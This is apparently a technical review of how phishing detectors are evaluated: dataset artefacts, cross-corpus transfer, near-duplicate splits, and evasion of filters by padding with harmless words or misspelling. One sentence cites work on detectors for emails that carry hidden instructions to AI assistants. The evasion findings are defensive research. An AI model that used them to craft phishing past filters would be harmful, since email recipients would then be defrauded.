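The two sets of words also reflect different things. The study ranked the words in each email by the model's general importance scores. For decision trees, these scores show how much a word helped separate the classes during training, regardless of which class it indicated, so "account" can top both lists. People named their words alongside a verdict, and what someone says about a decision may differ from what caused it. With only twenty test emails, each one accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, so the study is more useful for illustrating the difference than for measuring it.

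### Naming the collection

A list of weights doesn't show how much of a detector's performance depends on corpus markers. To investigate this, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan ran several experiments on the six public collections. They tested two linear TF-IDF models, logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier, but no transformers. The support vector classifier also learns one weight per word, but places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes.

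A few word counts are evidently enough to identify which collection an email came from. Logistic regression trained to name the collection instead of the email's class was right 97.22% of the time, and the support vector classifier was right 98.06% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time if the six collections had been equally large.

Next they returned to the phishing detectors and inspected their strongest features, which included corpus markers, dates, terms from web addresses and domain names, and pieces of email headers. They then ran an ablation, removing artefacts to see what depended on them, and masked selected features to measure how sensitive the detectors were to them. They concluded from the inspection and the masking that the detectors rely partly on artefacts.

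The masking is the more important evidence because it tests the phishing detector itself. A model trained to identify archives will learn the markers that distinguish them. A phishing detector trained on the same emails could in principle ignore those markers, so only an experiment on the detector can show that it uses them.

Even so, a change in results after masking does not prove that a detector relied on artefacts. The name of an email list only identifies the dataset, but a domain name in a link may be real evidence of fraud, and masking it would harm a sound detector too. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan called the last step "targeted artifact masking" in their May 2026 preprint and "targeted feature-sensitivity masking" in the journal version. The second name is more accurate because the experiment shows only that a detector is sensitive to a feature. A useful control would be to mask the same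 number of words that carry equal weight in the detector but clearly concern fraud.

### What the source can give away

How far a recognisable source helps depends on how the classes are spread over the sources. Consider a detector that recognises the collection perfectly, knows nothing else, and always guesses the more common class in that collection. Its accuracy is

accuracy = Σ share(s) × max(p(s), 1 − p(s))

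where share(s) is the fraction of all emails that come from source s, and p(s) is the fraction of that source's emails with the phishing label.

Suppose a dataset takes its phishing from Nazario's inbox and its legitimate mail from Enron's employees. Then p is 1 for one source and 0 for the other, and the formula gives 100%. Anything that distinguishes a researcher's inbox from an energy company's mail in 2001 predicts the label, including the names in the greetings, the year, the products people mention, and the way a program saved the files.

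The full merge of six collections is less extreme. In Hamid and colleagues' cleaned version, the two fraud-only collections supply about 6% of the emails. If each of the other four were split 60 to 40 between the classes, knowing the collection would give 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.6, or about 62% accuracy. That is far below the usual 98%, so recognising an email's collection can't explain the benchmark scores by itself. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's detectors also kept some of their performance on collections left out of training, which they could hardly have done by recognising collections alone.

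This calculation still understates the problem, because one collection may draw on two sources. Enron and Ling-Spam, for example, both combine legitimate mail from one source with spam from another. "Enron" and "vince" separate the classes within a single collection, so a test that treats the collection as one source misses their effect. For the same reason, balancing the classes within each collection doesn't guarantee that the data are free of source markers.

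### Spam under a phishing label

Removing every corpus marker would not correct mislabelled data. If someone merges spam and phishing collections and labels all the malicious mail "phishing", the detector learns to recognise unwanted mail, some of which is deceptive, rather than phishing specifically.

If a "phishing" class contained 870 honest but unwanted advertisements and 130 frauds, a perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag only the frauds and have a recall of 13%. A detector that flagged every advertisement and missed every fraud would have a recall of 87%. Training would also favour flagging the advertisements, because they are labelled 1. Correctly giving an honest advertisement a score of 0.01 would produce a cross-entropy loss of 4.6, while a score of 0.99 would produce a loss of 0.01.

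These proportions are invented but plausible. If half of the emails that Hamid and colleagues merged are malicious, the two fraud collections make up about 13% of the malicious class, though some of the other mail in that class is fraudulent too.

This helps explain the weight on "medication". Many spammers sold drugs in those years, so the word needn't be a marker of any one archive. It correctly predicts the label that the researchers used, but that label wrongly counts drug advertisements as phishing. Masking can't correct this, and a cross-corpus test may not reveal it if both collections make the same mistake.

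Merging spam and phishing has a practical defence. Mendes and colleagues say that both are unsolicited, unwanted and deceptive, and that both try to get the recipient to do something. A mail administrator who wants to block both may be content with a detector that doesn't separate them. But some spam is honest advertising, so a score on merged data can't support a claim about detecting deception.

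*Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) describes a dataset with better labels. It separates phishing, spam and legitimate mail, and also records what each email is meant to make the reader do, such as open an attachment or follow a link, and which emotion it appeals to, such as urgency, greed or curiosity. Because the request and the tone are labeled separately, researchers can pick out calm frauds or urgent advertisements and test whether a detector responds to the request or the tone.

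### Testing a suspected cue

Inspecting weights works only when someone recognises the suspicious words. A reader who had never heard of Enron might take "vince" for an ordinary name. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search and then tests whether a model depends on what the search finds. The experiments cover language tasks other than phishing detection, but the procedure would carry over.

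A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false test in code, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The program runs these tests on 5,000 training examples and keeps the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, an inference benchmark, the word "never" passes easily. The odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word is present.

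A model trained on the dataset may or may not use that association. The next step is to test the model on examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. If "enron" is a suspected cue for legitimate mail, these examples would be phishing emails that contain "enron". If the detector classifies them as legitimate more often than it does other phishing emails, it probably relies on the word.

Those emails might differ in some other way, so in the last step a language model rewrites the text to remove the cue while keeping the meaning that determines the label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's probability for the suspected label before and after the edit, and accept the cue only if the probability falls significantly on average.

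Of ten cues on MNLI, this procedure confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. BERT used some cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both were trained on the same data. In a sentiment task, the procedure found cues in the dataset, but the model relied on none of them. The presence of a shortcut in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a given model uses it, so the 97% success in identifying collections doesn't settle whether phishing detectors rely on such shortcuts.

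Applying this procedure to email raises two difficulties. First, when a text contains several cues, the procedure normally removes them together, so part of the effect credited to one may belong to another. The second, more serious difficulty arises if all the phishing comes from one source and all the legitimate mail from another. There may then be no phishing emails containing "enron" for the comparison before the edit, and researchers would have to insert the marker into phishing emails themselves.

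### When no single word is responsible

Even a complete list of suspicious words may miss most of an artefact. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news dataset built in much the same way as many phishing collections. It pairs 21,417 genuine articles from one news agency, Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserve it) with recall:

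F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A value of 1 means no errors.

In one check, a metadata-only probe, Verma gave a classifier only the field that records each article's subject category. It scored 1.000 because the genuine and fake articles used entirely different category names. An equivalent probe for phishing might use only an email's date or file format. A high score would show that the label can be predicted without knowing what the sender wants, but not that a detector reading the text relies on the same cues.

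Verma then deleted the agency's name, which appeared in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and removed duplicates, because 19% of the test articles had exact copies in the training set. With the category field also excluded, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 100 words with the heaviest weights lowered it to 0.960, and deleting the top 1,000 still left it at 0.926. Those words included "said", "video", "getty" and the days of the week. The genuine articles were written in the style of a news agency and the fake ones in the style of websites, and that difference affected the whole vocabulary.

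If removing "enron", "vince" and "houston" greatly reduced a phishing detector's accuracy, that would show the detector had relied on those words. But a small drop wouldn't rule out that it was identifying the dataset, since Enron's office mail from 2001 presumably differs from a phishing collection in hundreds of smaller ways.

A second easy check is to train on very little data. With 543 articles, 2% of the training set, the classifier reached 0.933, which Verma takes as a sign that the task doesn't require real inference. A similar result would be weaker evidence for phishing, because a few hundred advance-fee letters should be enough for a detector to learn to catch others from words that describe the fraud itself.

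Using a more capable model did not solve this problem. On a random split, a fine-tuned DistilBERT scored 0.9993, ahead of the best linear model's 0.9905. Verma also trained both on some subject categories and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures ranking without a threshold, fell by 5.2 percentage points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT. Training on earlier articles and testing on later ones barely reduced the linear model's performance, because the publishers had kept their habits. For the same reason, a phishing detector could look equally sound when tested on next year's mail from the same mailbox.

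The hardest test used LIAR, a separately built set of short political statements with verdicts from fact-checkers. All the models scored an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The statements average 18 words against about 415 for the articles, so the change in length and genre may explain some of the failure. Fake news is also harder to detect than phishing, because an article's text rarely shows whether it is true, while some frauds can be recognized from their text alone. Experiments on email are therefore needed to measure how much performance a phishing detector keeps when the source of its data changes.

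## How much of the benchmark score survives on other data

A random split can inflate a detector's score even when every email comes from the same archive. Bulk senders reuse their text, so most collections contain emails that differ only in a name, a date or a link. When some of these near-copies land in the training set and others in the test set, part of the test set nearly duplicates the training data.

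A TF-IDF detector benefits from duplicate emails through their rare words. Suppose three copies of a fraud signed by "Dr Brackwell" are in the training set. The name occurs nowhere else, so it has a high rarity factor, and training can give it a positive weight because it appears only in phishing. The surname then raises the phishing score of a fourth copy in the test set.

Real filters also receive repeats of known campaigns, so recognising a copy is useful. But a detector can do this just by memorising particular messages, and a score that mixes repeats with new emails doesn't measure how well it would handle a fraud nobody has sent before.

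### An audit of DataPhish 2025

DataPhish 2025 deliberately includes four versions of each of its 3,075 original emails, one written by a person and three by language models, for 12,300 in all. If a random split puts 70% of the emails in the training set, roughly 97% of the test emails would have at least one other version there, since the chance that all three are left out is about 0.3³, or 2.7%.

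Hakim and colleagues audited a random split from an earlier version of their study and found that 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails (96%) had another version of the same original in training. Their detector at the time worked by retrieval, looking up the stored emails most similar to the new one. Its recall was 99.1% overall, 99.7% on emails with another version in training and 82.1% on the 89 without one.

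The direction of that difference is believable, but its size is uncertain. The 89 emails include spam and legitimate mail, while recall counts only phishing. A recall of 82.1% would fit 23 phishing emails caught out of 28, and with a sample of 28, the true recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 92%. A retrieval detector also gains more from copies than most detectors do, because it works only by finding similar emails, so we can't correct other detectors' scores by subtracting the same 17 points.

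The audit also turned up copies between collections. On average, 602 of the 900 phishing emails in a DataPhish test set belonged to a family with a near-copy in the older training mail, because much of the human-written phishing in DataPhish overlaps with Nazario's collection. Someone who trained on Nazario and tested on DataPhish would have believed they were running a cross-corpus test, and two-thirds of the phishing would have been familiar. (The audit concerns the January 2026 release. The makers have since generated a different dataset.)

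### Keeping copies together

Hakim and colleagues replaced the random split with a six-step procedure that keeps each group of related emails on the same side of the split.

1. Convert each email to lower case, standardise the spaces and shorten every web address to its host name. Link emails that are now identical.
2. Cut each email into overlapping runs of three to five characters, so that "verify" yields "ver", "veri", "verif", "eri" and so on. Weight the runs by TF-IDF, which turns the email into a list of numbers.
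3. Compare the lists by cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b is a · b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no runs in common. Link any two emails that reach 0.90.
4. Link all the versions of the same DataPhish original.
5. Merge linked emails into groups. If A links to B and B links to C, all three go together, even if A and C look quite different.
6. Send 70% of the groups to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, keeping the class proportions similar. Repeat with five random seeds.

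For tests across collections, they also removed every test group containing an email with a similarity of 0.80 or more to the training mail.

The 12,300 DataPhish emails reduced to 2,699 groups, fewer than the 3,075 originals, so some originals were close to one another. The older collections shrank much less. Nazario and SpamAssassin together went from 7,374 emails to 6,638 groups, and a sample of 4,000 legitimate CEAS emails went to 3,813. Other public phishing mail can be more repetitive. *PEEK* (2024), a study that generates new phishing emails from old ones, started with about 70,000 emails and kept 13,800 after removing duplicates and close matches and applying length limits.

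Character matching can miss paraphrases, because two emails with the same story in different words can score well below 0.90. Step 4 catches the paraphrases in DataPhish because the dataset records which emails are versions of the same original, but most collections don't record this.

Copies are not the main reason for the high scores on the old collections, though. Hakim and colleagues kept the groups apart and still found near-perfect accuracy on a mixture of Nazario's phishing and SpamAssassin's legitimate mail. Each class in that mixture comes from a different source, however carefully the data is split. Measuring how much this matters requires mail from other sources.

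### Training on one collection

In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed cross-corpus tests. They standardised eight datasets, trained DistilBERT and five kinds of word-count classifier on 70% of each dataset, and tested every detector on held-out mail from all eight. They repeated the whole procedure five times. Two of the eight datasets are second versions of Enron and Ling-Spam. TREC is a large spam-filtering collection from the mid-2000s, and Chataut was released in 2024.

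These F1 scores need a baseline. A rule that flags every email has a recall of 1 and a precision of s, the share of phishing in the test set, so its F1 is 2s / (1 + s). This baseline ranges from 0.27 on Ling-Spam to 0.89 on Chataut. The last row of the table gives it for each test set, calculated from the class sizes. Figures in bold are for detectors tested on their own collection.

| Detector and training data | CEAS | Enron | Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | TREC | Chataut |
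|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression, CEAS | **0.98** | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression, TREC | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.73 | **0.94** | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT, CEAS | **1.00** | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 | **0.99** | 0.56 |
| DistilBERT, Chataut | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.62 | **1.00** |
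| Flag everything | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The score of the logistic regression detector trained on CEAS fell by an average of 0.51 on other collections. On Enron and SpamAssassin, it did worse by this measure than flagging every message. DistilBERT's score fell by 0.30 after the same training, and it usually transferred better than the word-count models. This is the reverse of Verma's result with fake news.

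DistilBERT trained on Chataut scored 1.00 on that dataset but did not transfer at all. Its scores on other datasets match the bottom row to within 0.01, which almost certainly means it flagged nearly every email. A naive Bayes classifier (another word-count model) trained on CEAS had an F1 of 0.83 on CEAS but only 0.01 on Ling-Spam and 0.05 on SpamAssassin, which means it caught almost no phishing in those two datasets.

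Scores fell very little when classifiers were moved from TREC to Enron, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because most of the legitimate mail in the 2005 TREC spam track came from the Enron mailboxes.

### Training on all collections but one

Training a detector on several pooled collections should make it rely less on words that help in only one of them and more on words that work in each. For example, "vince" separates spam from legitimate mail in Enron but is useless in Ling-Spam.

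The results of Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan fit that expectation. When their linear models were trained on a single collection, F1 varied widely from one pairing of training and test collections to the next. When they trained on five of the six public collections and tested on the sixth, logistic regression scored between 0.8201 and 0.8994 and the linear support vector classifier between 0.7607 and 0.8910. These scores are well below the usual 98% but well above the worst single-collection results. They are also hard to compare with each other because two of the six collections contain only fraud. A detector tested on fraud alone can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is 1 and an F1 of 0.82 corresponds to a recall of about 0.70.

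Pajola and colleagues ran a similar test with seven datasets for training and one for testing. A small neural network on TF-IDF features scored between 0.89 and 0.98, while DistilBERT ranged from 0.46 on SpamAssassin to 1.00 on the second version of Enron. The 1.00 shouldn't count as transfer, because the first version of Enron was still in the training data. The 0.46 is about what a classifier would score by flagging every message. Pooling the datasets also lowered the models' average scores on the collections they were trained on, from 0.95 to 0.90 for logistic regression and from 0.99 to 0.95 for DistilBERT.

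Even a good pooled detector can fail if phishing becomes more or less common. In simulations by Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan, detectors trained on phishing-heavy data kept high recall at a fixed threshold but lost much of that recall when the number of alerts was limited. Detectors trained on data with little phishing flagged too few messages when attacks were common.

### A synthetic workplace

All of these tests move classifiers between old collections, mostly of spam. Pajola and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate newer emails without publishing anyone's real mail. Their program first created 250 fictional companies in the UK and US, 60 in Italy and 50 in Germany. For each company, it wrote five employee profiles with details such as job title, current projects and hobbies. It then wrote ten scenarios for each employee, five legitimate and five fraudulent, and turned each into an email. The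 phishing scenarios specified details such as whom the sender was impersonating, what the sender wanted and which persuasion technique to use.

The E-PhishLLM collection had 16,616 emails after malformed output was removed, about 69% of them in English. One recipient, Marco Bianchi, works for an automation firm in Modena. He receives an ordinary request in English for a video call about supply delays, and an email in Italian, supposedly written on his manager's behalf, telling him to verify his company credentials through a link.

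E-PhishLLM removes a major weakness of the old mixtures. Its legitimate and fraudulent emails come from the same model and concern the same people and companies, so a classifier can no longer infer an email's label from its source. The labels are also cleaner, since the fraudulent half contains phishing but no advertisements. Thirty participants with some background in cybersecurity rated how convincing a sample of phishing emails was, from 1 to 5. E-PhishLLM averaged 3.41, Nazario 2.65, SpamAssassin 1.57 and Enron 1.45. Much of the supposed phishing in the last two collections is plain spam, which partly explains their low scores.

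Detectors trained on the old datasets did badly on the English part, which has 5,996 phishing and 5,506 legitimate emails. Those trained on a single dataset had F1 scores from 0 to 0.73, with DistilBERT between 0.55 and 0.71, and no detector trained on all eight scored above 0.75. Flagging every email would score 0.69. The detectors trained on Chataut had the best results overall, at 0.69 to 0.71, but that is little or no better than flagging every email, which the DistilBERT version seems to do.

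*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* says that classical models lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy. This is hard to check because Pajola and colleagues report F1 in the paper itself and leave accuracy to their online materials. If a detector's accuracy fell 40 points from 98%, it would be 58%, compared with 52% for flagging every message in a test set that is 52% phishing.

Most of the emails can be classified correctly from their text. Of fourteen large language models that judged the same messages without any training on phishing datasets, twelve reached an F1 of at least 0.8, and the best reached about 0.95. The models may have used cues other than the request, though, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the legitimate and fraudulent emails from different instructions and may have given each kind a recognisable style.

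A low F1 also doesn't prove that the older detectors had learned nothing useful. Misplaced thresholds could explain some of the loss, as they did on DataPhish. Polished corporate prose from 2025 is also very different from the text of a 2002 mailing list, and the paper's F1 scores can't separate the effect of this change in style from a failure to recognise fraud.

### Ten years of phishing against one old office

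*AURA*, by Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), has the most encouraging results. Their detector, also called AURA, first scores an email's links, and passes the message to a fine-tuned DistilBERT if the links are inconclusive or absent. They trained the DistilBERT on eight email collections, including SpamAssassin, CEAS, three years of TREC and two sets of synthetic mail. The full system had an F1 of 0.9858 on held-out mail from those collections.

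They then tested it on malicious mail from 2015 to 2025, taken from Nazario's collection and Bruce Guenter's archive of spam sent to bait addresses. F1 was 0.9502 on Nazario's collection and 0.9436 on Guenter's archive, a loss of about four points.

| Year | Recall, Nazario | F1, Nazario | F1, Guenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.9744 | 0.9595 | 0.9476 |
| 2016 | 0.9781 | 0.9491 | 0.9314 |
| 2017 | 0.9932 | 0.9793 | 0.9310 |
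| 2018 | 0.9772 | 0.9715 | 0.9665 |
| 2019 | 0.9809 | 0.9692 | 0.9123 |
| 2020 | 0.9528 | 0.9532 | 0.9471 |
| 2021 | 0.9556 | 0.9569 | 0.9381 |
| 2022 | 0.9462 | 0.9388 | 0.9490 |
| 2023 | 0.9467 | 0.9350 | 0.9282 |
| 2024 | 0.9096 | 0.9263 | 0.9245 |
| 2025 | 0.9133 | 0.9245 | 0.9220 |

The decline on Nazario's phishing looks gentle in F1 but steeper in missed attacks. AURA missed under 1% of the phishing from 2017 and about 9% of the phishing from 2024 and 2025. The spam-trap results go up and down without such a clear trend.

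With the links switched off, DistilBERT alone scored 0.9501 on the training collections, 0.9178 on the Nazario test and 0.9090 on the Guenter test. These losses of three or four points are far smaller than most of those in the table of single-collection results.

But all the legitimate mail in both tests comes from Enron and was written no later than 2002, so it differs from the malicious mail in source and is at least thirteen years older. A detector that only recognised Enron mail would get a perfect score in every row. AURA evidently wasn't doing only that, since its precision on the Nazario test implies that it flagged about 5.5% of the Enron messages. Still, its training data included the 2005 TREC collection, which contains a good deal of mail from the same Enron employees. The annual figures therefore show how well AURA catches malicious mail from successive years when the legitimate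 mail is old and similar to some of its training data. They don't show how it would classify legitimate office mail from 2025.

The phishing test emails may not be entirely new to AURA either. Berjawi and colleagues say the test sets don't overlap with the training data, but one of their synthetic training sets is PhishFuzzer, which *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* describes as real emails plus six model-written variants of each. At least some of the real emails came from a copy of Nazario's collection dating from no later than 2021. Berjawi and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but that would leave the variants in place. If any of those original emails are in the test set, the overlap would have helped AURA in the earlier years, which are its better ones on Nazario. Berjawi and colleagues prefer the explanation that phishing became more sophisticated after 2021, which would produce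 the same pattern.

Datasets often pair Nazario phishing emails with legitimate Enron emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses 2,500 Nazario emails from 2015 to 2024 and 2,500 Enron emails for both training and testing. Choosing recent phishing emails makes such a dataset look more current but widens the date gap between the classes.

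### Several changes at once

Training a detector on CEAS and testing it on E-PhishLLM means moving from 2008 emails, written by many people and taken from a filtering competition, to 2025 emails generated by one language model. The topics also shift from bulk advertising towards company business, and the label means something different. A lower score reflects all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the original score came from alarm words, corpus markers or any other single cause.

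Differences in labelling alone can cause a large drop in score. Rabbi, Champa and Zibran list 481 messages in Ling-Spam as phishing, though the dataset's makers labelled them as spam. A detector trained on such labels may do badly on a collection where the label means fraud. Some emails in the Chataut dataset may be mislabelled, which would partly explain the low scores in its column. Two large language models did poorly on it but scored above 0.86 on every other dataset that Pajola and colleagues tried, and after checking some of its emails by hand, the researchers doubted that all its labels were right.

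F1 can also fall from one dataset to another when the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the phishing and flags 10% of the legitimate mail on every dataset. On CEAS, where 56% of the emails are labelled phishing, its precision is 0.92 and its F1 is 0.91. On Ling-Spam, where 16% are, its precision drops to 0.63 and its F1 to 0.74. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would avoid this problem, because at a fixed threshold recall depends only on the phishing emails and the false-positive rate only on the legitimate ones.

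A more informative design changes only one class of email. Hakim and colleagues kept Nazario's phishing throughout and switched the legitimate mail between SpamAssassin, CEAS and Ling-Spam. This change alone pushed the trained detectors past their limit on false alarms in four of the six pairings. However, the topic, period and style of the legitimate mail all changed together. Isolating the effect of wording requires emails that make the same request in different words, such as the model-written versions in DataPhish.

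## What added or misspelled words do to the verdict

The simplest way to change an email's wording without changing its request is to add harmless text. If someone pastes three paragraphs about a project below "Reply with your password", the email is still a request for a password, so a detector that classified emails by their requests would give the same verdict as before.

A sum of word weights isn't that stable. In the five-word model, two harmless words let a fraud through because their negative weights cancelled part of the total. Padding can lower a score even when the added words have no weight at all. Many TF-IDF programs scale each email's list of values to a length of 1, so that long emails don't automatically get larger totals. Added words take up part of that fixed length, and the values of the original words shrink. If the squared TF-IDF values of the padding add up to k times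 those of the original text, and the two share no words, each original value is multiplied by

1 / √(1 + k)

Suppose the words in a fraudulent email add 3.5 to a bias of −2, so that z is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Neutral padding with k = 1 reduces the words' contribution to 2.47 and the score to 0.62. With k = 3, the contribution falls to 1.75 and the score to 0.44, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the email.

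Padding also dilutes an embedding of the whole email. In the simplest kind, the email's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so a message that is half fraud and half small talk lands midway between the two. Suppose the fraud and the padding have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. If the padding is r times as long as the fraud, the cosine similarity between the padded email and the original is

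1 / √(1 + r²)

If an embedding is the average of a message's word vectors, and the averages for the fraud and the padding are perpendicular and equal in magnitude, the cosine similarity between the original fraud and the padded message depends only on their relative lengths. It is 0.89 when the padding is half as long as the fraud, 0.71 when it is equally long and 0.45 when it is twice as long. Modern embeddings are more complicated than an average, but they still represent the whole text in one list of numbers.

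### Good words in Hotmail spam

Spammers were already padding their messages with extra words in the early 2000s. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how well this worked against two filters that add up weights, naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy model (here, logistic regression). They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. They set the thresholds to flag 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they attribute partly to mistakes in the volunteers' labels.

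Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a sender would have to add to get half the blocked spam past each filter. The table gives ranges because they drew the words from different collections of ordinary English.

| How the sender chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the email look more like spam | Makes the email look more like spam |
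| Common English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words more typical of ordinary text than of spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Brief testing against the filter | 59 | 20 |
| Extensive testing against the filter | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to spam backfired. Most email was spam by then, and much of it contained random words, so an arbitrary dictionary word had become weak evidence of spam. A word's weight depended on how senders had recently used it as well as on what it meant.

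Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to fool once a sender could test messages against it, because it relied more heavily on a few words. In logistic regression, the feature most indicative of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% in naive Bayes. Extensive testing took more than 60,000 trial messages on average, and brief testing took between 3,000 and 4,300.

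Padding spam with words found by testing reduced the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that logistic regression blocked by more than 99%. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters with padded spam in the training data and tested them on fresh messages padded from the same lists. Both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. Retraining changed the weights of the overused words, but the filters still added up weights, so a sender with a new list could start again. Lowd and Meek say they hope filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

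*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) also reports a gap between random and chosen words, in tests of detectors for emails that carry hidden instructions for an AI assistant. Adding random legitimate text did not lower a linear detector's recall, but adding words chosen for their strongly negative weights did. Testing with random padding may therefore overstate a detector's robustness against an attacker who knows its weights.

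### The start and the end of an email

Unlike a word count, a transformer uses word position, so where the added words go can matter. Liu and Stirewalt, in a poster from Washington State University, tested this on about 82,000 emails labelled as phishing or benign. Their TF-IDF detector was about 98.6% accurate and their DistilBERT detector about 99.7%. They assumed that an attacker could edit the text but not access the model's weights.

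The detector caught 99.70% of the phishing emails before any changes, 99.00% after Liu and Stirewalt added harmless office words at the end of each email, and 95.90% after they added them at the start. The detector isn't named in the results table, but it appears to be DistilBERT, based on the 99.70% figure. The table also has no row for words inserted in the middle, and it's unclear which position the poster's label for its strongest attack refers to.

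These losses are small compared with the collapse of the Hotmail filters, and smaller than the loss from rewriting the emails with a language model. Still, adding words at the start raised the share of phishing emails missed almost fourteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.1%. Liu and Stirewalt suggest that transformers may be especially sensitive to the first few tokens. Another possible cause is DistilBERT's 512-token limit. In a long email, words added at the end fall beyond the limit and have no effect, while words added at the start push out some of the original text. Repeating the test on short emails would distinguish between the two explanations.

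Heavier padding does more damage. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) padded malicious emails until harmless text made up 80% of the body. The F1 score of a word-based Bayesian filter fell to 0.0243, which implies a recall of at most about 2.5%, since half the emails in their collection are malicious and half are legitimate. The score of a publicly released DistilBERT phishing model fell to 0.7284, not far above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every email.

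Padding emails with extra prose lowered the score of Shang and colleagues' detector by only about one point, from 0.9675 to 0.9579. The detector compares parts of an email with one another, such as the brand it mentions and the domain it came from, and extra prose doesn't make mismatched parts match. But much of this evidence comes from headers and links, so the result doesn't show that a text classifier could be equally robust. Shang and colleagues also didn't let the attacker adapt the padding to the detector.

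### Scoring an email in pieces

If padding works by dilution, a detector can resist it by scoring parts of the email separately. Hakim and colleagues tested this with their own detector, CyberCane, which scores an email by how similar its embedding is to those of known phishing emails. A second version also scores each segment of about 500 characters and keeps the highest score, whether from a segment or the whole email.

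The table shows recall on phishing emails from the DataPhish test sets before and after appending an equal length of legitimate text from the same dataset's training portion. Each row uses a different source of older legitimate mail to set the threshold, which stays the same for padded and unpadded emails.

| Legitimate mail behind the threshold | Whole email: before | Whole email: padded | Segments: before | Segments: padded |
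|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 86.4% | 51.7% | 82.0% | 71.7% |
| CEAS | 78.4% | 24.9% | 77.1% | 64.1% |
| Ling-Spam | 94.7% | 85.4% | 88.9% | 83.6% |

Whole-email scoring looks fairly robust in the last row only because the threshold was so low. With legitimate mail from Ling-Spam, it flagged 26.9% of the honest DataPhish emails. With legitimate mail from CEAS instead, it flagged 1.4%, and padding hid most of the phishing it had caught without padding.

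Segment scoring kept 83% to 94% of its original recall, and doubling the padding barely changed that. It probably missed some emails because a short fraud doesn't fill a segment, so the segment with the request also contains padding. On unpadded mail, segment scoring reduced false alarms in all three settings, for example from 5.4% to 2.7% with SpamAssassin, but it also lowered recall by one to six points.

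Hakim and colleagues also tested conventionally trained detectors on padded versions of the same emails. Segment scoring kept a larger share of its recall than the best of these in two of the three settings, so training on both phishing and legitimate email didn't prevent the loss of recall. Segment scoring prevents much of that loss by keeping the suspicious passage apart from the rest of the email, but the score still measures resemblance to earlier phishing rather than the sender's intent. Hakim and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the method in other ways.

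### Misspelled words

Misspelling words, unlike adding them, removes evidence that the detector would have used. A person can usually read a word with one wrong letter, but a model with a fixed vocabulary may treat it as unknown.

Kulal and colleagues tested this on five kinds of classifier that used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. They averaged the word vectors in each email, leaving out words that weren't in the model's vocabulary. They then ran four automated attacks on 498 phishing emails, searching for small character edits that would change a classifier's verdict. They report these tests only for Word2Vec, so the results don't show how TF-IDF detectors or transformers would respond.

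Heavier editing reversed many more verdicts. One attack could make up to 30 character changes per email. Against logistic regression, it altered about 30% of the words and reversed the verdict on 423 of the 438 emails the classifier had caught. Another attack, which could change only one character per word in a limited number of words, altered about 6% of the words and reversed 35 verdicts.

Kulal and colleagues defend against these attacks by correcting the spelling and splitting run-together words before the email reaches the classifier. They trained one set of classifiers on text treated this way and another on text with only basic cleaning, then attacked both. After each attack, they cleaned the altered emails and classified them again. By their measure, spelling correction seems to work very well. Under the 30-character attack, logistic regression correctly identified 94% of the altered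 emails after correction, compared with 16% after basic cleaning.

That measure covers only emails the classifier had already missed. The table instead gives recall over all 498 emails, calculated from the published counts for logistic regression. The calculation assumes that emails still caught after an attack were also caught after cleaning. Before the attacks, recall was 88.0% with basic cleaning and 89.0% with spelling correction.

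| Kind of attack | Basic cleaning | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 character changes per email | 16.5% | 83.9% |
| Up to 16 character changes, including look-alike letters | 25.3% | 84.1% |
| Changes to more than half of the words | 46.8% | 52.2% |

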